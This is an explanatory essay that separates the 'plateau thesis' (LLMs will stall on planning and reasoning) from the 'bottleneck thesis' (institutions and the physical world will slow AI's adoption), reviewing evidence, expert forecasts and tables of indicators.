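# Will AI stall, or will the world slow it down? The plateau thesis and the bottleneck thesis

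## What the two theses claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2020s, but informed people disagree widely about what will happen next. The forecasts in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%.

People who expect AI to change little tend to give one of two reasons. The plateau thesis is the forecast that the technology will soon stop improving. The bottleneck thesis is the forecast that it may well keep improving, but that hospitals, courts, firms and power grids will adopt it slowly however good it becomes. In everyday argument, people blur the two into a general doubt about AI, although different evidence bears on each and one could be true and the other false.

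### The systems and how people measure them

Most of the dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A developer trains a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and then trains it further to be useful. A reasoning model is an LLM with an extra round of training by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a checking procedure rewards the attempts that succeed, and the training makes such attempts more likely. The model learns to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early reasoning model. Late that year, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor compared the effect to a person working through a maths problem with pen and paper.

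Capability here means what a system can do when tested, not how widely or usefully people employ it. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score near the top, so their scores no longer distinguish them. A time horizon measures capability by how long tasks take skilled people. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its 80% horizon will be shorter because it must succeed more often.

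Diffusion is the spread of a technology through people, firms and institutions, including the changes they make to use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives an example for each stage: LLMs are the method, an AI code editor is a product, individuals making simple apps are early adopters, and extreme personalization of software would be the eventual adaptation. Counting the people who have tried a chatbot measures only a small part of diffusion.

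### The definitions

The plateau thesis is that AI built on present methods will stop improving substantially within a few years because it cannot plan or reason explicitly. The bottleneck thesis is that social and physical limits will keep deployment and its effects slow, no matter what AI can do.

The definition of "present methods" above includes reasoning models as well as larger models. In late 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. Narayanan and colleagues thought that "scaling as usual", meaning larger models and more text, had ended with GPT-4-class models, which had already used most of the readily available data. But they also expected rapid short-term gains from inference scaling, in which a model uses more computation on each answer. A forecaster could therefore have announced a plateau that winter only by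 excluding reasoning models. Anyone allowed to call each new stage of training a new method could defend the plateau thesis indefinitely.

The plateau thesis would not apply to a wholly different kind of AI. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, an earlier use of the plateau label, argues that LLMs could level off even if AI as a whole does not.

The word "because" also adds a causal claim to the plateau thesis. Progress could stall for lack of money, chips or data, which would make the forecast correct but the stated reason wrong. Alternatively, models might improve substantially while remaining poor at explicit planning.

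Narayanan and colleagues distinguished the two theses when they called the furious debate over a capability slowdown ironic, because they saw only a very weak link between gains in capability and real-world usefulness. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) drew the distinction most clearly in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, where they point out that any forecast of AI's economic effects is a joint forecast of capability and diffusion, and that public discussion often merges the two. They asked economists, AI professionals and others about each separately.

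### Four combinations

Neither thesis implies the other, and some people accept one while rejecting the other. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, for example, expect AI eventually to automate most cognitive tasks, but at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, rejects both theses. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* puts the start of a self-improvement loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI, two to ten years away. The two camps set out their differences, and a surprising amount of agreement, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

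| | Deployment is fast | Deployment is slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability continues to improve** | AI Futures Project | Narayanan and Kapoor; many of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed |
| **Capability stalls** | No clear holder | Daron Acemoglu, with reservations |

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, is hard to classify. According to AI Frontiers, he thinks AI learns "easy" tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result, but makes little progress on "hard" ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class. This implies a limit on useful capability, though he does not forecast that progress will stop on a given date. *A Bear Case* also comes close to the bottom row but does not belong there. It argues that none of the known routes leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks), but it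 predicts continued progress and declines to call the outcome a plateau.

It is hard to name anyone who defends the position in the bottom-left cell, but it is coherent. Models could stop improving next year while firms rapidly put the existing ones to work.

The two theses are logically independent, but the outcomes they describe may be causally linked. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains Narayanan and Kapoor's view that each round of AI progress has to wait until the previous one is widely deployed, because developers need what they learn from real use. Leicht, in *homeostatic ai progress*, describes a related mechanism in which fast deployment provokes economic and political friction, which weakens the incentive to develop AI further. If either account is right, a bottleneck could produce a plateau, so a forecaster should not multiply the probabilities of the two as if they were independent.

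### Human-level AI soon, social change late

An extreme version of the view in the top-right cell combines very short timelines to AGI with very long timelines to a transformed world. Ajeya Cotra, who studies how the world might anticipate very advanced AI, suspects on her blog Planned Obsolescence that many people who worry little about catastrophe now hold this view.

She proposes comparing the views by supposing that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. On the fastest view, they make centuries of progress within months or less, once AI has finished improving itself. On what specialists call a "slow" view, AI must first automate factories and chip production too, but the world still becomes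 unrecognisable within years. The sceptics, as she reads them, expect research to go modestly faster, or only to keep up a pace that would otherwise have slowed. She adds that some of the apparent gap comes from loose use of "AGI", because the people with the shortest timelines often have a less demanding milestone in mind.

Cotra suspects that others believe this, and the survey by Karger and colleagues fits that suspicion. Its "rapid" scenario has AI surpassing humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Respondents were told that the scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or difficulties of integration could delay its use. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. If it came about, the median economist expected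 the US economy to be growing at 3.5% a year in 2050, compared with 2.5% without that assumption. The difference compounds to an economy about 25% larger by mid-century, which is a large gain but far from explosive growth. The economists were very uncertain, and their 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7%.

The economists expected moderate effects even though a capability counted as achieved in the scenario only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as humans do today. This condition removed unreliability, one of the main obstacles that Narayanan and colleagues cite.

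Most of the disagreement among these experts is about what happens to the economy at a given level of capability (the columns of the table), not about the level itself (the rows). Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the study's estimate that only 5.2% of the variance, a measure of how widely forecasts spread, lies between the capability scenarios. Karger and colleagues contrast this with the view, which they credit to Cunningham, that people differ mainly over how fast capability will advance.

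### Three meanings of "AI cannot do X"

Arguments for a plateau often shift between three claims. One is that present models fail at some task. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation with Cotra, Narayanan describes playing rock-paper-scissors with each new model. He lets the model move first, so he wins every time, but the model might attribute his wins to skill at predicting its moves. This example describes only how particular models performed at a particular time. A later model, o3-mini, did a bit better, though it still made mistakes about taking turns.

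Another claim is that the method can never do the task. Acemoglu makes this kind of claim when he argues that, without clear criteria of success, AI can only imitate average human behaviour. One clean success would refute such a claim, but repeated failures could not prove it.

Neither statement implies a date by which progress will stop. Models might be permanently bad at one thing and keep improving at many others, or developers might add a component that supplies the missing ability. The plateau thesis needs a third claim, that progress will stall by some date, and only this claim is a forecast. The other two can support it, with further argument about why the missing ability matters so much.

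### Three lengths of delay

"Bottleneck" covers a similar range of claims. A lag of years is almost uncontroversial, since companies have to build products and customers have to learn to use them. A lag of decades is a more substantive forecast, and it has precedents. AI Frontiers estimates that electrification took about 40 years and computerization about 20. In 2024, Narayanan and colleagues thought it might take a decade or more to build products that fully used even the capabilities of that time.

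In the strongest version of the bottleneck thesis, no gain in AI capability shortens the lag. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates the idea with a research process that has two steps, summarizing papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Each step depends on the other, so even if summaries were instant, pipetting would be a weak link, a necessary task that is hard to speed up and therefore limits the whole process. But a good enough robot could do the pipetting, so the strong version needs a delay that greater capability can't remove, such as one caused by a legal requirement, a biological process that can't be sped up, or people's unwillingness to hand over a decision.

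Because the bottleneck thesis is defined as holding "whatever AI can do", it requires this last kind of delay. Its best-known advocates claim less. Narayanan told Cotra that he thinks a long delay is most likely but "not logically required". In the joint statement with the *AI 2027* group, he and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade. The statement uses "strong AGI" to mean systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans. They think that timeline is unlikely because they believe such systems need feedback from the real world over a long period.

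Reliability could fall under either thesis. Narayanan treats it as separate from capability, so a system may be able to do a task but still fail too often to be left unsupervised. Cotra suspects that one or two missing capabilities, such as noticing one's own mistakes and learning from few examples, explain most of the unreliability. A workable rule is to count errors as a capability limit if a better model removes them, and as a bottleneck if only long experience in each particular workplace does.

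### An older division of the debate

A well-known alternative, from Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), sorts people by how much change they expect. "Transformationalists" hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society, while "skeptics" doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, regard the change as inevitable, and weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, regard it as likely. Weak skeptics dispute the transformationalists' growth curves, and strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology over the long run.

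According to Fisher and Severini, three questions divide the camps: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead one can sensibly predict, and whether innovations will outpace the obstacles to further innovation. They describe three possible worlds: stagnation, where obstacles outgrow innovations; a steady state, where the two keep pace; and a "singularity" of runaway growth, where innovations outgrow obstacles.

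The scheme helps show how much of the disagreement concerns history and temperament, but it is less useful here because "can or will" puts both theses in one camp. Fisher and Severini also think these disagreements may never be fully resolved. That seems right for claims about the fate of civilisation but too pessimistic for claims about the next several years.

Their own material contains a warning against calling a plateau early. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who favours S-shaped curves, fitted one to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected use to level off at around 72%. The figure for the United States is now about 92%. Modis offered his number only as a rough estimate, but the example shows that a curve's ceiling is hard to predict even after the curve starts to bend.

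### What would count as evidence

Narayanan suggests testing broad worldviews by collecting indicators for each and then using judgement, because they can't be reduced to a single yes-or-no question. The criteria below follow that approach. The obfuscated tasks in the second row are planning problems in which testers replace the meaningful names with random strings but leave the logic unchanged. A model that has learned to plan should still be able to solve them, unlike one that relies on familiar wording.

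| Where to look | Supports the thesis | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Plateau:** new tests with room to improve, and time horizons | Successive models gain little over about two years | Gains continue at roughly the earlier pace |
| **Plateau:** obfuscated and longer planning problems | Accuracy collapses, and newer models do no better | Newer models close the gap by themselves |
| **Bottleneck:** time from proven capability to routine use | Decades, or no movement where law and liability bind | A few years, including in medicine and other regulated fields |
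| **Bottleneck:** output and employment | Both stay near trend while capability climbs | Both leave their trend as capability climbs |
| **Bottleneck:** transfer from the laboratory | Each new field needs its own long period of real-world learning | Systems trained on code, games and simulations handle messy tasks at once |

The two-year threshold in the first row is a judgement, chosen because a pause of a few months proves little, as the winter of 2024 showed. The last row comes from Narayanan, who told Cotra that strong transfer from games or simulations would count against his thesis. He also agreed that either of two other observations Cotra proposed would shift his view substantially: a general personal assistant that worked well out of the box by 2025 or 2026, or AI companies giving their own systems broad authority over staff, purchases and money.

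People often cite benchmark saturation and foolish chatbot errors as evidence, but neither should carry much weight. In the 2025 joint statement, both camps expected most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, so saturation counts somewhat against a plateau but cannot show how fast deployment will go. Both camps also said they would not be much surprised if AI systems still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, so a chatbot's foolish error does not settle the dispute either.

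Slow diffusion so far is weaker support for the bottleneck thesis than it looks, because *AI 2027* also expects diffusion to be fairly gradual until strong AGI exists, and to break from that pattern only afterwards. If capability does stall, slow adoption might also reflect tools that were never good enough. The fairest test of the bottleneck thesis is to measure how long the world takes to use something AI can already do well and cheaply.

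## The case that AI will stall on planning and reasoning

In AI research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, when each action changes what is possible next. A classical planner is a conventional program that searches through sequences of actions until it finds one that reaches the goal. There are five arguments that LLMs cannot plan or reason in this way, or cannot do it well enough to keep improving. They start from different premises, so evidence against one may not refute the others.

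### Retrieval in place of search

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) describes how LLMs produce text as approximate retrieval. An LLM rebuilds a plausible continuation word by word from patterns in its training data, whereas a database returns exactly what was stored in it. This makes LLMs inventive, but it also means that they cannot guarantee an exact copy of even a text they were trained on.

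He divides planning into two parts: knowing what each action requires and changes, and assembling the actions into a sequence in which no step interferes with another. LLMs are good at the first part because people have written a great deal about how to do things. The second part often takes a long search. He thinks many claims that LLMs can plan confuse the two. For example, a wedding plan that nobody intends to follow exactly can look complete even if some of its steps conflict.

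*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) adds an argument from computing time. An LLM spends a constant amount of time on each token, the word or word fragment it produces at each step. No program can settle every yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, and some of these questions take enormously long to settle, yet an LLM answers them as fast as it answers anything else. The paper concludes that the LLM cannot be working the problem out.

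In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the programmer Taylor Lunt puts this limit at 96 successive steps for GPT-3. The model has 96 layers, and information passes through each layer once per token, so it cannot do a longer calculation without writing something partway through. His example is the Collatz procedure, which halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps, so GPT-3 could give the count in a single token only if it had memorised it.

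The obvious objection is that a model can write down its intermediate steps and read them back, so harder problems get more computation. Kambhampati and his co-authors replied in a footnote that step-by-step prompts or training change the task. That reply applies when a user supplies the steps, but a reasoning model generates its own. Lunt replies that writing out steps, known as chain of thought, is a poor substitute for real deliberation. He compares it to writing one word every ten seconds and forgetting everything about the problem in between.

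His comparison overstates the loss, because LLMs keep the internal results they computed at earlier words and can consult them at later ones. The theoretical computer scientist Cole Wyeth made a similar overstated claim in *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (2025) and amended it after a reader objected. A second reader pointed out that the number of layers still caps how many successive steps a model can take without writing anything. A model therefore has to write out any long deliberation, which constrains it but does not rule out search.

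Kambhampati's group also tested GPT-4 on obfuscated planning problems. Its accuracy collapsed, while classical planners had no trouble. He doubts the usual remedies will help much. Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on solved planning problems, may improve its guesses, but he thinks this turns planning into more retrieval.

Asking a model to criticise its own plans relies on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. That is true of many algorithms, but there is no reason to expect it of a system that retrieves both the answer and the criticism. In one group's tests on graph colouring, a puzzle in which neighbouring points must have different colours, self-criticism made GPT-4's results worse. The model failed to recognise correct colourings it had already produced and moved on to wrong ones.

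None of this implies that AI will stall. In the group's LLM-Modulo proposal, an LLM suggests plans while a separate, reliable program checks them and reports the faults, and such a combination could improve for years. By 2025, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues were crediting reasoning models with leading the recent advances in planning and problem solving (*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*). They attribute the gains to reinforcement learning, which they say builds the checker's verdicts into the model.

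They still deny that the chain of thought shows valid reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. This is a good reason to distrust the chain of thought as an explanation of the answer. It has little bearing on whether the answers will keep improving, so the argument is now about how the models work.

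### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a more mathematical argument in a debate at New York University in March 2023. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the tokens before it, so a mistake becomes part of the input for every later token.

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ. The model succeeds half the time when the number of steps satisfies *p*ⁿ = 0.5. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln *p* = ln 0.5, so *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

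| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,931 steps |

LeCun concluded that with any fixed error rate, a long enough answer is almost certain to go wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same algebra to reach an optimistic conclusion. When *p* is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the feasible task length ten times greater. Task lengths can therefore keep doubling while the gains in accuracy per step shrink.

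The formula assumes that the error rate is constant and that the model never fixes its mistakes. If a model with 99% accuracy caught and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would perform like a model with 99.9% accuracy, and its 50% length would rise from 69 steps to 693. If one mistake made the next more likely, the model would fail sooner than the formula predicts.

The result also depends on what counts as a step. LeCun counted every token, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens would need an error rate below about one in 14,000 to succeed half the time. But a clumsy word or an abandoned attempt rarely ruins an answer, so far fewer than 10,000 steps are critical.

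Sinha and colleagues tested how errors build up in a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the experimenters had supplied both the knowledge and the plan, the model could fail only in carrying out the plan.

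All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, still had an error-free total in fewer than half of its runs. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones that were also nearly perfect on a single step.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns at controlled rates. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, handled a long record well if it was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. LeCun's formula therefore overestimated the accuracy of ordinary LLMs.

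By contrast, the accuracy of the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on held steady at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The paper offers two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to complete the task rather than merely continue the text. The model may also have approached each turn afresh because the setup removed earlier chains of thought from the record. Telling models to recheck their work was much less effective, because some ran out of room and others made new mistakes while checking.

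The team also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models could do no more than six. With one, GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 steps.

Adding numbers is much simpler than a real project, where a model must also choose among many possible actions. The researchers regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Their result still answers the general form of LeCun's argument. Compounding errors cause a stall only if error rates stop falling and models cannot learn to recover, and the mathematics gives no reason to expect either.

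### Text without a world to plan in

LeCun also argues, independently of error rates, that a system needs a model of how the world behaves in order to plan, because it must predict what each possible action would do. He thinks text contains too little of this knowledge because people seldom write down what everyone can see. In 2022 he gave the example that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

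GPT-4 could answer the question the following year. This suggests that text contains more knowledge of physics than LeCun supposed, though one correct answer doesn't show that a model reliably understands physics.

He would rather train systems on video and other sensory data, and have them predict an abstract summary of what will happen next that leaves out the unpredictable detail. Such a system could plan by search, predicting the results of several actions and choosing the best. If he is right, there is a limit to what models trained on text can do, but his argument doesn't show how high that limit is or when they will reach it. The argument also applies less well to newer LLMs, many of which learn from images as well as text.

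### Outside the range of the training data

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks often fail to generalize beyond their training examples. In an early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even numbers, which end in 0. A person would soon infer the rule "repeat the input". The network failed on odd numbers, because it had never had to produce a 1 in the last place.

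Marcus concludes that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training examples and badly on those that don't. A rule that contains a variable, such as "for any *x*, return *x*", works even for inputs that nobody has seen before. More data widens the range a network covers but leaves the network just as unreliable outside that range. He therefore favours hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

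It is hard to say where the range of an LLM's training data ends. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Bear Case*, pictures the models' competence as a set of separate points, the problems whose solutions appear in the training data, each with a small neighbourhood around it. He thinks models seem to generalise widely only because people have a poor idea of what that data contains. In Wyeth's milder version, the data forms a fairly dense net. Most new questions fall between the strands but close enough to one for the model to generalise from it, sometimes by discovering the underlying rule.

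In Ruthenis's version, a sceptic can answer any success by saying that something similar must have been in the training data. The claim becomes testable only if people agree which problems are new before the model attempts them. They can do that by using obfuscated tasks or freshly generated ones, like the dictionary sums.

Marcus's argument describes a lasting weakness, but it implies a stall only if the range of the training data stops growing, perhaps because developers run out of useful text. Developers can also extend that range by generating problems for reinforcement learning, though Ruthenis and Wyeth doubt this will be enough.

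### Checkable problems and open-ended work

In reinforcement learning, a program can check millions of answers by comparing maths answers with known solutions or running tests on code. No one has an equivalent way to judge whether a research question is worth asking. Ruthenis and Wyeth, both writing on the forum LessWrong in early 2025, expected this kind of training to make models better at problems with checkable answers but do little for the rest.

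Ruthenis thought it would produce tools that were reliable on certain fixed tasks but failed on others. He thought longer chains of thought, or training in which an AI model grades the answers, might help, but only by a fixed amount. In his view, even mathematics is only partly checkable, because a program that can verify a proof cannot identify which new idea would transform a field.

He thinks LLMs mainly lack the ability to recognise a good idea, and that users don't notice because they supply that ability themselves. Someone who picks the one useful suggestion out of ten may credit the model with the choice. Kambhampati makes the same complaint about studies in which a person keeps prompting until the plan is right. He compares the LLM to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues.

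Wyeth relies more on history. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an ancestor of modern neural networks, in 1958, and a network first shocked the field by how well it classified images in 2012. Progress took several new ideas as well as more computing power. Wyeth thinks intelligence consists of distinct functions, and suspects that LLMs cannot learn efficiently and continually, or reorganise what they know. Writing out a chain of thought would not supply these functions, because the model would first need to turn a rich mental process into discrete words without losing what mattered.

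Wyeth's main evidence was that LLMs had "never done anything important". He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and made no new connection in science, despite having memorised more than any person could. One reader countered with a second-hand story about a chemist whose failed synthesis worked after an LLM suggested a change that the chemist could not then find described anywhere. Another observed that most people have made no discoveries either. Wyeth replied that the failure is more surprising in a system that knows so much.

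Wyeth expected reinforcement learning to remain hard because it always had been. A better objection from the same discussion is that earlier systems started with no prior knowledge, while an LLM has already learned many of the individual steps and needs only to learn to combine them. Another reader noted that developers could have about 2,000 times GPT-4's training computation by 2028, and that scaling up the same training process may produce new abilities that nobody designed. Wyeth conceded that he had overstated one of his claims about slowing progress.

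The dispute is over whether skills learned from maths and code transfer to other tasks. They might, if the practice teaches habits that are useful everywhere, such as noticing a mistake or dropping an approach that isn't working. The reasoning models' resistance to their own earlier errors is slight evidence of this, but they showed it while adding up numbers, which is a checkable task like maths and code.

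Of the five arguments, this one comes closest to predicting a stall, because it implies steep diminishing returns wherever results are hard to check. It would still allow rapid progress in mathematics and programming, so how strongly it supports a stall depends on how much valuable work people can break into parts that a program can check.

### Sutskever's reasons for new methods

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, has reached a similar position. In a talk in December 2024, he argued that training on ever more text would end because there is only one internet. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said that models generalise far worse than people.

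Sutskever compared today's models to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, though he thought the models had practised even more. Another student who practises for 100 hours and also does well is, he thought, likely to have the better career. He expected existing methods to improve for a while and then level off, though companies could still earn enormous revenues from them.

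That is very nearly the plateau thesis, and it comes from someone who helped create the technology. But he blames poor generalisation much more than an inability to plan explicitly.

### The predictions they made

Kambhampati makes an undated claim about what LLMs are, while several of the others made testable forecasts. Lunt, for example, says outright that he expects LLMs to plateau. He divides thinking into a shallow kind, which covers recall and step-by-step logic, and a deep kind, which makes new and useful connections. He believes LLMs have improved only at the shallow kind.

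| Who and when | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that an object moves with the table under it | No date |
| Marcus, end of 2024 | In a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI: AI will manage fewer than eight of ten tasks, which include writing prize-worthy books and making Nobel-level discoveries | End of 2027 |
| Wyeth, February 2025 | The missing functions will probably take decades to find | No fixed date |
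| *A Bear Case*, early 2025 | GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 | GPT-5's release |
| *A Bear Case*, early 2025 | AI will probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | End of 2025 |
| *A Bear Case*, early 2025 | LLMs will be widely used tools, with no AGI and no autonomous engineer worth ten ordinary ones | The 2030s |
| Lunt, 2025 | People will broadly acknowledge that LLMs are plateauing, and AI will not outperform most AI researchers or coders | End of 2027 |
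| Sutskever, November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away | 2030 to 2045 |

Some of these predictions are harder to check than they look. Ruthenis used "GPT-5" to mean a model trained with about 100 times as much computation as GPT-4. He warned in the discussion under Wyeth's post that OpenAI would probably give the name to a combination of its existing systems. He predicted progress on FrontierMath, but added that the test might instead remain unsolved for years. He also wrote that his other predictions might no longer hold if AI "solved" mathematics as a whole.

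Wyeth explained most clearly what would change his mind. A reader asked how he would react if, by the winter of 2025, an LLM were the main contributor to a paper in theoretical physics or pure mathematics. He said he would change his view completely if the results were true and at least somewhat novel.

Lunt's forecast of a plateau is partly about opinion, because it depends on what people acknowledge. He also expected that by the end of 2027 AI would stay on task much longer without supervision and beat a wide variety of video games it had never played. Someone who judged progress by those abilities would not see a plateau.

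## The case that society and the physical world will slow AI down

AI could keep improving for decades and still change the economy slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known argument for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025. Their use of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but "on the timescale of decades".

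In September 2025 they published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. Interest in the essay had surged after the release of GPT-5, apparently out of disappointment with the model. They found this strange because their forecast allows for rapid advances in capability, so they do not think a weak model supports it or a breakthrough would refute it.

### From a new method to a changed workplace

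The argument divides a technology's progress into four steps: invention (a new method), innovation (a product), early adoption, and adaptation. The last two make up diffusion. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives each step its own speed limits and measure of progress.

| Step | Speed limits | Measure of progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Invention** | Herding, in which researchers crowd into the same few ideas | Benchmarks |
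| **Innovation** | Getting a product through the last awkward cases; making it reliable | Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a tool |
| **Early adoption** | Time to learn; safety | Surveys |
| **Adaptation** | Reorganising firms; changing laws and norms | Economic indicators |

Speeding up one step shortens a process only a little if another step takes much longer. Suppose invention takes five years, building a product two, early adoption three and adaptation 20. If AI made invention instantaneous, the total would fall only from 30 years to 25.

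Later steps can also slow earlier ones, since developers need to learn from real use. In a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra describes two delays this would cause: real-world failures take time to occur, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

Second Thoughts contrasts AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player in history within three hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which go through field trials at every stage and have been in development for about 20 years. Narayanan thinks most work is unlike chess. In medical research, for example, missing knowledge holds people back more than slow thinking does, and some of that knowledge can come only from running experiments.

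The guide cites the uptake of reasoning models in ChatGPT as evidence of slow diffusion at the product stage. Almost a year after the models became available there, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. But the guide also reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose automatically when to reason, so a change to the product removed much of the barrier.

Institutions are harder to change than users' habits. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the consequences of not modernising it are plain. Narayanan and Kapoor expect users' habits to change slowly but predictably, while reforms that need many parties to agree could take almost any length of time.

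### Exam scores and useful work

AI can pass the bar exam, which people in the United States usually must pass to practise law. But as Narayanan points out, lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. This is a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what its users want to know. An exam can be a reasonable test of people because those who do well usually have other skills the job requires. That inference is much weaker for a model trained on more legal text than anyone could read.

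Two models with the same score can also differ greatly in value, because the score doesn't show how their errors are distributed. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a firm's legal questions correctly. One fails only on tax questions, so the firm can send those to a person and use the model for the rest. The other fails unpredictably, so someone has to check every answer, which may take as long as answering the questions from scratch.

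Narayanan separates legal work that involves processing information, such as summarising, translating and searching documents, from work that requires creativity or judgement, such as constructing an argument or interpreting a law. AI's success at the first kind is easier to score, but it is weak evidence about how well AI can do the second.

Benchmarks still have value. The authors want to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard into an early warning system that reports when AI agents reach the capability needed for large effects in a particular field. They think reaching that threshold will not always be enough to produce those effects, but they accept that it would be a harder test of their claims about non-technical barriers.

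### Why consequential tasks come last

People can start using an AI meeting summarizer and discover its faults as they go, because a mistake does little harm. A wrong diagnosis can kill someone, so doctors need evidence that serious failures are rare before they hand over the decision, and rare failures take a long time to measure. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one case in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 cases in a row without a failure. A better model has to pass the same test, so this delay doesn't shrink much as capability grows unless regulators accept simulated cases.

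The AI as Normal Technology guide uses an American Medical Association survey to show that adoption figures can mix the two kinds of task. Most doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from letting AI make the decision.

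These figures are too old to describe medicine in 2026, but the distinction still matters. It also suggests that AI may influence important decisions long before anyone allows it to make them. According to the paper, even unreliable AI is very helpful for detecting errors, because a doctor can ignore a false alarm.

### Knowledge, law and the physical world

Arjun Ramani, an economics correspondent at The Economist, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, published the essay in The Gradient in 2023. They note that output per person in the world's leading economy has never grown at a trend rate above 3% a year, despite steam engines, electricity and computers. They therefore want strong evidence before they accept that AI will be different.

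One argument for a slowdown is about tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot easily write down. Someone with an excellent kitchen and a detailed recipe may still cook badly without experience. Experts often know things that no book or website covers, because they have never bothered to record them. If much of the economy depends on such knowledge, AI will have to acquire it through practice, which is hard to arrange for jobs like running a multinational firm or teaching a child to swim.

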